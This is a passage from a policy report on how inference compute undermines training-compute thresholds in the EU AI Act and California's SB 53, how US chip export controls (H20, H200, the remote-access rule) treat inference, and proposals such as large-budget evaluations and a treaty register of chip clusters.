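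The same example would be less clear in California. With ten times as much compute in both stages, pre-training would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations and data generation 4 × 10²⁵. SB 53 counts compute used for the training run and later modifications, which on a natural reading excludes compute used to generate data before the run. There is a stronger case for counting attempts generated during reinforcement learning, because the law expressly includes reinforcement learning.

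### How exact the count can be

The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider whose true total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ could therefore estimate 9.3 × 10²⁴ in good faith and conclude that it need not notify anyone. The provider must report its best estimate and document its assumptions, so it may not simply choose the low end of the range. Erben and colleagues compared two standard ways of estimating training compute for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so disagreements of this size are normal.

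Generated data makes one of the methods less reliable. In that method, a provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their theoretical speed and the percentage of that speed they achieved. Chips achieve a much lower percentage when generating text. If H100s achieve 40% in pre-training and 4% in generation, the pre-training in the example would take about 5.6 million chip-hours and the generation 28 million. A provider that applied 40% to all of these hours would report 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the true figure. The provider therefore has to estimate the two activities separately, and a regulator checking the result needs to know which chips were used for each.

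### Compute after release

A provider does not have to count the inference it sells toward the training-compute threshold. If customers used 10²⁶ FLOP over a year to run a model pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would remain below the threshold. The threshold is meant to measure what training put into the weights, and inference doesn't change them.

Further training is different because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to develop a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. A provider that releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold and have to notify the Commission. The words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 give the provider some room to argue otherwise.

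The guidelines address several other ways of staying under the threshold. Ansari lists four techniques from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer merges or starts from, which removes much of the advantage of reuse. It can't make a similar adjustment for inference, because a developer reporting its total can't know how much compute each future user will spend on a task.

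Erben and colleagues consider such techniques outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers, because users adopt them downstream. But developers also decide how long their models reason by default and sell products built around large inference budgets. Ord suggests that OpenAI's deep research, an agent based on o3, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP even if it falls below that threshold. He offers no measurement to support this, but if he is right, OpenAI itself put the extra capability on the market.

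### Evaluation, designation and company size

A provider above the EU threshold can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets its duties. Ord reports that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model's risks. This could matter a great deal, since AISI's cyber tests showed that a small token budget can hide what a model can do. Enforcement may be uneven at first, because the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may not use consistent ones. The requirement also doesn't help with models that the law hasn't already classified as a systemic risk.

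The Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Recital 111 include a model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools. A smaller model that became dangerous through long agent runs would fit these criteria well. The duties apply once the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months.

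The Commission can designate a model only if it knows about it. A provider whose model is below the compute threshold generally has no duty to notify the Commission until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators of capability, as the Act allows. The Act also does not specify how much inference compute to use when comparing a model with the most advanced ones. A small model using 50 million tokens per task might match a leading model at ordinary settings but fall well short of the leading model when both use 50 million tokens. The choice of comparison could determine whether the Commission designates the small model. Outsiders who spend heavily on running a model may be the first to discover what it can do, and recital 111 states that a model's full capabilities may become clearer only after its release.

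SB 53 has no equivalent power, so it doesn't cover a model that stays below 10²⁶ operations, however capable the model becomes. Its revenue test doesn't change this, because a large company falls under the law only if it has also trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A rule based on company size alone would cover a big developer's models whether their capability came from training or inference, but it would miss a small company, or a thief, with one powerful model and a large inference budget.

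California's SB 53 has an advantage over the EU rules for models that a company uses only internally. Ord points out that the EU threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places the model on the EU market. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the use of models to help build their successors.

### Hooker's criticism and the filter reply

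The best-known critique of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. According to Erben and colleagues, she argues that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Better data and optimisation can raise capability without more training compute. Ansari, also summarising her argument, adds that techniques applied at inference can do the same. Hooker also finds no clear scientific justification for a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and expects any fixed number to become obsolete quickly.

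Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for further scrutiny, not as a measure of how dangerous they are, and recommends that regulators have a way to update it. A filter can be fairly crude if better tests follow. A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, citing benchmark results and details such as the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

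Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than every model with some fixed level of capability. This makes inference scaling less of a problem. If a larger inference budget improves every model by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same and the threshold still selects the most advanced models. Models below the threshold would overtake those above it only if they gained more, and the comparison of OpenAI's two open models suggested that the larger one usually gains more from extra tokens.

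The argument that a compute threshold is a first filter works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The provider of a harmless model has to do some paperwork until tests show it is harmless, but nobody tests a model below the threshold. The EU can correct this by designating a dangerous model that the threshold missed, and California can't, so Hooker's criticism is stronger against California's law.

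Since inference can make up for roughly a tenfold difference in training compute on many reasoning tasks, a cautious regulator might lower the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ to cover more of these models. Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising it to 10²⁶, because they think 10²⁵ already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would stretch the regulator's capacity. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 have confidence intervals that run from 25 to 2,007. This uncertainty about its future workload gives the regulator good reason to hesitate before lowering the threshold.

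### Duties compared with prohibitions

These gaps matter less for a law that triggers duties than for a regime that denies compute, partly because developers have less reason to exploit them. To escape the EU's duties through inference, a company would have to train a weaker model and then pay more for every answer that needed the missing capability. Few companies would accept that to avoid evaluations and incident reports, especially since the Commission could designate the model anyway. Under a ban on training above the threshold, heavy inference would be one of the few lawful ways left to improve, so developers at the threshold would work hard on it.

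A threshold that triggers duties rather than a ban also allows the largest models to exist, so regulators can study them. Ord expects the most capable systems to remain those with a lot of training compute, since they can use inference scaling too. Tests on those systems would give regulators some warning of what smaller models may soon do with more inference compute. If everyone obeyed a ban, the best models would all be trained with just under the threshold amount of compute, and the threshold would no longer help regulators tell which of them needed attention.

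Mistakes are also easier to correct when the law only imposes obligations. The Commission can designate a model it missed, or amend the threshold, and the provider then has to do the work it had avoided. A regime meant to keep a capability from certain parties, such as the US export rules on chips, fails as soon as one of them obtains it. This difference is smallest where a single use could cause a catastrophe. An attacker who needs only one good answer from an unexamined model can do the same harm under either kind of law, and if the developer has published the weights, designating the model later won't recall the copies.

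## How chip export controls treat inference

US export controls on chips are the main rules that deny computing power to whole countries. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has required a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China and several other countries. A company that can't get the chips can't use them for training or inference, so premise 4, that the controls leave inference unrestricted, looks false here. In practice, the controls had two large gaps. Chinese companies could buy a chip that was slow at training but good at inference, and until November 2026 it appeared that they could lawfully rent faster chips in other countries.

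### How the rules measure a chip

The 2022 rule combined two measurements. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS now calls the score total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the number's length in bits makes speeds at different lengths comparable. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

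The second condition mattered mostly for large training runs, because one chip or a server of eight can run many models. Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similarly slowed H100. Both kept their full speed on the arithmetic that matters for AI, so the A800 ran models small enough for one chip as well as the A100 did.

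BIS closed this route in October 2023 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the condition on connections. Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* sets out the new limits. They use TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The top category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covers two further groups:

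- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

None of these limits covers memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory. The 2022 rule didn't count traffic with memory as data exchange either. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the hardware controls focused on processors until December 2024, when BIS restricted the stacks of fast memory that go into AI chips. The restriction covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a permitted processor. A Chinese chip maker therefore couldn't import the stacks for its own designs, but its customers could still import them inside Nvidia's H20 chip.

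### The H20 against the H100

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 limit, and its density of about 2.9 is under the 3.2 limit. To meet these limits, Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's, but gave it more and faster memory. The table also includes the H200, a later version of the H100 with better memory. The last two rows are calculations for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total.

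| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Time to read all the weights once | 20.9 ms | 17.5 ms | 14.6 ms |
| Batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 295 | 37 | 206 |

To generate one token, the chip has to read every weight from memory and perform two operations with each. When serving a single user, the chip spends almost all its time reading weights. The H20 could generate at most 57 tokens per second for that user and the H100 at most 48, so the H20 is about 19% faster despite its much lower TPP.

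Operators normally serve many conversations together in a batch. The chip reads each weight once and uses it to calculate the next token in every conversation, so the reading time stays the same while the amount of arithmetic grows. At one byte per weight, the two take equally long when:

batch size = operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at a batch of 296 ÷ (2 × 4.0), or 37 conversations. Above that number, arithmetic speed limits its output, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44 conversations. Once the batch reaches 295, the H100 generates 6.7 times as many tokens per second as the H20.

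The H20 suits an operator with a few demanding tasks. A company answering short questions from millions of people can easily fill large batches and would much prefer the H100. Reasoning models weaken that preference because their long chains of thought make large batches harder to run.

### What long reasoning does to the comparison

The chip stores intermediate values for every token already in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and it has to read all of them each time it generates another token. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B stores about 164,000 values per token. At one byte per value, a 10,000-token conversation needs 1.6 gigabytes. Because each conversation has its own stored values, a batch of conversations can't share one read of them the way it shares one read of the weights.

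The stored values also take up memory. Once the weights are loaded, a single H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for six conversations of 10,000 tokens, and an H20 has 26 gigabytes, enough for 15. Operators often link eight chips in a server and divide one copy of the weights among them, which leaves more room for stored values. The next table gives the most tokens such a server could write per second if reading from memory and arithmetic overlapped perfectly and the chips lost no time communicating.

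| Length of each conversation | Eight H100s | Eight H20s | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 112,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 tokens | 14,600 | 15,500 | 1.06 |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,450 | 1,770 | 1.22 |

With short conversations, the H100 server is far ahead because it can fill a large batch and use its arithmetic speed. At 10,000 tokens the two are about level, and at 100,000 the H20 leads by roughly the difference in memory. The crossover length would differ for another model, since some models store fewer values per token. The H20's advantage therefore extends beyond underused servers running small batches to any server whose memory is full of long chains of thought.

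The H20 remains slow at reading new text. A model processes a prompt's tokens together, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read them. At full speed, a single H100 would take about 7 seconds to read 100,000 tokens of computer code and an H20 about 47 seconds, not counting the extra work that long texts require. This is a serious weakness for agents, which read far more than they write. An operator with both kinds of chip could use the faster ones to read prompts and the H20s to write responses.

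The chip's strengths also carry over into one kind of training. If an H20 cluster matches an H100 cluster at generating attempts for reinforcement learning but takes 6.7 times as long to update the weights, its total time depends on how the work divides:

- If generation takes 80% of the time on H100s, the H20 cluster needs about 2.1 times as long.
- If generation takes 95% of the time, it needs about 1.3 times as long.
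- In pre-training, which has no generation stage, it needs about 6.7 times as long.

A limit on arithmetic speed therefore holds back pre-training much more than it holds back the work that made reasoning models possible.

### The licence for the H20 and its reversal

In 2025 the researcher Venkat Somala was among those who argued for banning H20 exports. The chip's specifications support this argument. BIS had set its limits before reasoning models appeared, when slow chips seemed safe to sell. Once extra inference could improve a model's results and help train its successor, a chip with a low TPP could still add to frontier capability.

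In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, so the controls now took account of the features that made the H20 useful. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The US government had told the company that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Export rules define a supercomputer by its theoretical speed and physical size, so this reason applied whether buyers would train models or run them.

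The restriction on selling H20 chips to China lasted about three months in practice. In July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to make Chinese developers depend on American technology, while withholding the best ones.

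In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved to case-by-case review of licences for chips going to China and Macau with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It described this as necessary to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. The H200 falls below both limits. It has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth, so a Chinese buyer who gets a licence no longer has to choose between a chip for training and a chip for inference.

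BIS limited the number of chips and who may use them, rather than relying on a weaker chip. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also check its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The cap limits both training and inference, but half of the US shipments of a popular chip could still provide a very large amount of computing power.

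### The argument for keeping customers dependent

Lutnick's argument favours selling chips for inference in particular. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to chips from the Chinese company Huawei takes time and money. Each sale also gives Nvidia revenue for research and takes a customer from Huawei, which would otherwise learn from that customer's complaints. If the chips on sale are poor at pre-training, the United States gets these benefits without giving Chinese developers the means to train the largest models.

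The US chip industry makes a broader version of the argument. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told BIS that a worldwide licensing system risked undermining American leadership. The US government accepts part of this argument. Even when BIS tightened the controls in November 2026, it repeated its commitment to having the world adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS, 2026).

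Dependence on a particular company's chips is probably weakest in inference. Running a finished model requires a smaller set of operations than training one, so engineers can move it to another company's chip with less work. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while using Huawei's for inference. If that is typical, selling China chips for inference creates less dependence than selling it chips for training, and it is the training sales that the controls are meant to prevent.

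The buyer's government can also refuse the bargain. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025, soon after Washington had allowed sales again. But the newsletter ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Applications that large show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips after four years of controls. They are weaker evidence that sales prevent China from building its own chips, since a company short of computing power may buy all it can get from both Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers.

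Dependence also gives the United States less leverage than it first appears to. A government can stop future deliveries, spare parts and software updates, but the chips already delivered keep working for years. The seller gives up computing power now for influence later, which makes sense only if buyers can't do anything dangerous with the chips in the meantime, and reasoning models make that harder to assume.

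### Renting what a company could not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could use one in a data centre in Malaysia. BIS had advised cloud providers that supplying computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new policy on remote access as a major exception to that advice. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, explains that Chinese companies had long used rented chips to train models and provide inference services.

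ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Their share is higher, about a third, for the computing power that Chinese developers could use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk warns that these numbers are illustrative. In April it had estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's total, but it lowered that estimate after building a new model.

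BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology, so the term doesn't refer to systems beyond today's. Anyone who exports or transfers a covered chip now needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies if the data centre gives this access to companies from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries with a parent company in any of these places.

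"Know" has a broad meaning. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS will presume that the exporter knew. The control also applies after delivery, so chips already installed abroad can become subject to a new requirement when their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. AnJie Broad calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027.

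BIS also maintains that some of this was never lawful. The 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads that phrase to include sending chips to a third country when a Chinese company is the main remote user, with over half of the computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim that a restriction few companies had noticed had applied for three years. The dispute will matter for penalties and for the history of the controls, because if BIS is right, the rental gap was mostly a failure of enforcement.

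### Whether the new limit separates training from inference

The rule's opening summary says that the restrictions will make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The background section describes a broader aim of preventing access to computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. The dangers it lists, such as coordinated cyber-espionage and the development of weapons of mass destruction, could come from running a model that someone else had trained. The 12 million limit applies to capacity, whether the chips are used to train models or run them.

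One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of roughly 760. If those chips ran at 40% of their full speed on 16-bit numbers, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 39 days and one of 10²⁵ FLOP more than a year. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training. A rule meant only to stop frontier training could therefore have a much higher limit, and ChinaTalk notes that the current limit is low enough to catch large inference deployments too.

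A cluster just below the limit can still do a great deal of inference. By the calculation for eight-chip servers, 758 H100s could run about 33,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens at once with the 70-billion-parameter model, each at about 42 tokens per second. That is similar to the number of agents Anthropic runs on its main internal platform, though real servers would perform well below this ideal and frontier models may be larger. The limit restricts a Chinese company that wants to serve a large population much more than one that wants to use a lot of compute on a few hundred difficult tasks.

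The way BIS adds up sites also favours inference. BIS counts separate data centres together only if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company running many independent copies of a model doesn't need that kind of connection, so it might rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at every one. Other customers would have to use at least half of each site's computing power, or BIS's reading of the 2023 rule would apply. Licensing officials might also treat the arrangement as evasion.

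AnJie Broad noted on 3 December that it is also unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each, a data centre could serve 50 companies with 700 H100s apiece, or 35,000 chips in total. If it applies to all of them together, four companies with 200 chips each would exceed it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise.

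TPP is also still a poor measure of inference capacity. An operator could reach the same limit with about 2,400 A100s, which together have almost twice the memory bandwidth of 758 H100s, so they could generate more tokens per second wherever memory is the bottleneck. The A100s would need more electricity and space. The H20 may not count toward the limit at all. If the 2023 thresholds still define the covered chips, it falls just outside them, and it isn't on AnJie Broad's list of covered Nvidia products, which the firm describes as incomplete. Few data centres outside China now have reason to install H20s, but the new rule could give them one. BIS could respond by informing exporters individually that they need a licence, as it did in April 2025.

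The control may reach inference that a Chinese company never runs itself. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that a licence is also needed if a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Providing a model could mean handing over its weights or letting the Chinese company query it over the internet. If it includes online access, an exporter might have to ask whether a developer in Singapore sells access to its chatbot in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) uses the equally broad phrase "train or supply models".

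ChinaTalk notes that the rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. The newsletter expects BIS to clarify this.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted one use, commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that it provides only for these systems, but it must submit a report to BIS. Holland & Knight quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, and which must base their choices on users' behaviour, past transactions or the attributes of the items. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) and Dechert's *New AI Export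 Controls* (2026) explain that systems with generative models, which produce new text or images, don't qualify.

BIS said it exempted recommender systems because they don't pose the same threat to national security. It based the exemption on the kind of model and its purpose. It could have exempted inference in general to protect ordinary commerce, but chose not to. The exemption also seems to include both training and inference for recommender systems, since a shop has to train its recommender before running it and the exemption covers computing power for such systems as a whole.

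That distinction is hard to check from outside. A data centre operator can see how many chips a customer rents and how much electricity they use, but a system that ranks videos and one that writes text can use the same chips at similar intensity. Under the "exclusively" condition, a company should not be able to use its recommender chips to run a chatbot at night, but enforcing this would require access to the customer's software or trust in the customer's report.

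ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with links to Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A company like that has a large and real need for recommender systems, as well as for its own chatbot and frontier models. If BIS reads the exemption broadly, much of the rented capacity could stay in place without a licence. A narrow reading would force the company to divide its chips between exempt and restricted work.

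The rule's effect also depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it enforces the limit. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not published criteria for deciding them. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The newsletter expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in chips because Chinese developers can learn from American models.

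### The end of the control on weights

The same rule removed the only part of the US export regulations for AI that used a training-compute threshold. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration had issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. It also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most capable models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

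Although training compute decided which models the control covered, its effect was on inference, since nobody can run a model without its weights.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and BIS says in its new text that nobody ever had. Its formal removal in November 2026 therefore changed little in practice. Developers still have strong commercial reasons to protect their closed weights, and thieves would have ignored a licence requirement. But BIS has strengthened its control over the hardware for running models while giving up its control over which models a foreign company may receive. An American developer could therefore lawfully make a permitted cluster below 12 million TPP more capable by supplying its model weights.

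### Whether any of these was a training-only control

None of these rules was a training-only control as this report defines the term. They restricted chips or weights, and denying access to either prevents inference as much as training. Morrison Foerster says the aim since October 2022 has been to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use to "develop and deploy" frontier models. The SIA objected that the 2025 framework's controls applied regardless of use or cluster size.

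The 2022 rule came closest to a training-only control in its effects, because its condition on connections between chips let Chinese companies buy chips that lost speed mainly in large clusters. The 2023 limits on total processing performance (TPP) had a similar effect because they left out memory bandwidth. These choices of measurement are not proof that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant to spare inference. It may have chosen figures that were easy to verify and that described the most advanced chips at the time.

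Premise 4 is therefore false for export controls as they stand, though until recently it was partly true in practice. These controls limit the total computing power in a country, and its government or companies decide how to divide it. A shortage is likely to affect the millions of people who want short answers before it affects a military or intelligence agency, because a few hundred chips are enough to give some important tasks very large amounts of computing power for inference. An export control can reduce how many such tasks a state runs each day, but it can prevent them altogether only by keeping out even small clusters or the weights of capable models.

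## Ways to extend controls to inference

Governments have more direct ways than chip export restrictions to limit the capability that inference adds to a model. They could lower training thresholds to account for that added capability, test models with large inference budgets, or supervise the chips, customers and weights involved in inference. Most of these proposals would still not cap how much inference an operator may run.

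### Lower training thresholds

The smallest change to existing rules is to divide the threshold by the amount of training compute that inference can replace:

adjusted threshold = training compute at which capability becomes a concern ÷ factor that inference replaces

Suppose a government is concerned about what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do when it answers briefly. On most reasoning tasks, extra inference compute can substitute for about a factor of ten in training compute, so the training threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP. If the main concern is a task where software can easily check each attempt, as in some kinds of hacking, the factor could be 1,000 and the threshold 10²² FLOP.

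Lowering the training threshold requires cooperation only from developers, who already count training compute. The lower threshold would cover new models that reach the worrying level of capability by reasoning for longer. It would miss models trained before the change, and it would also apply to many that nobody uses for long reasoning. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, so 10²⁴ would cost about $700,000 and 10²² about $7,000. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would therefore affect university laboratories and small companies.

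Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds should allow for the jump in capability from inference, but he doesn't specify how large the allowance should be, and his data aren't enough to determine it. On the test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Extra inference made up for less training compute at a somewhat better rate on this test than on the graduate science questions, and both figures come from short chains of reasoning.

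The size of the allowance also depends on which models the drafters had in mind. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters chose this figure partly by looking at current models, and they note that it is only slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴). Both are reasoning models, so a threshold judged by their capabilities already accounts for some of the gain from inference, and dividing it by the full factor of ten would count that part twice. The remaining allowance covers users who use far more inference compute on each task than the drafters had seen anyone use.

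### Tests with large inference budgets

A regulator could instead measure what a model does with a large inference budget. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap* (2026), argues for this on the basis of three gaps in rules that focus on training:

- Threshold decoupling: a model below the training threshold can match frontier capability if it gets enough inference compute.
- Evaluation staleness: tests at a fixed budget can't describe a model that customers later run with a larger one.
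- Reasoning opacity: auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and the reasoning that a model does show may not reflect what led to its answer.

*The Inference Gap* applies the same criticism to the safety policies that frontier developers write for themselves.

Caparelli Piochi illustrates the first gap with DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with about a third of the training compute that triggers the EU's duties. The example shows that a model below the threshold reached what was then the frontier. It is weaker evidence that inference was the reason, because the two companies' models also differ in data and training methods.

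He proposes three reforms. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model, and support this with signed technical specifications and logs that an auditor could use. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum. For high-risk applications, developers would also keep complete records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request. The EU could add all three to its code of practice as technical annexes, and none requires a research breakthrough.

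The budget declaration works less well for agents, because it applies to a single call and an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make all three gaps worse, and warns that their total inference compute can far exceed the compute used in training. That can be true of a whole deployment, but not of a single task. An agent that makes 300 calls of 100,000 tokens each to a 100-billion-parameter model performs about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it would take 1.5 million such tasks to match the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training in the first section's example. Declaring how much compute a customer can use on a whole task would be more useful, but the developer may not know this, since customers often write the software that makes the calls.

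A government institute can afford to test at large budgets, up to a point. At AISI's price of less than $60 for a run of 50 million tokens, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost up to $60,000. With 25 times the budget per attempt, they would cost up to $1.5 million. Users as a group will always be able to spend more than the evaluator, but testing at several budgets shows whether the score is still rising at the largest one. If it is, the regulator should treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do and add a margin.

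Someone also has to vouch for the test results. Ansari found that major providers offer tools for testing models and reporting the results, but none signs the reports in a way that lets outsiders verify them. A regulator that doesn't run or supervise the tests has to trust the developer's account of which model it tested and how.

Testing a finished model comes too late for a treaty that forbids a capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the finished model could do, but write that nobody can confidently predict this in advance. Their draft uses tests to correct the training thresholds. An international technical body could test models trained within the limits. It would also watch for better ways of using old models, because a new prompting method might make one perform much better. If the tests used large inference budgets, a regulator could use the results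 to work out the factor by which to adjust a training threshold.

### A register of clusters

MIRI's draft is the most detailed proposal for letting models run under supervision. It aims to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the draft's terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is currently worried enough to agree to them.

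| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Review of all code and data, approval by both US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from specific exemptions |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited |
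| Inference | No limit in FLOP, but monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s |

The cluster limit applies to speed or memory, whichever a set of chips exceeds first. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days, each country would move all larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, chips, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

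Inside those facilities, companies could continue to run existing services such as ChatGPT, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were not training a prohibited model. If inspectors couldn't confirm this, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft goes further than a training-only control because it attaches duties to inference clusters, but it doesn't limit how much compute goes into an answer.

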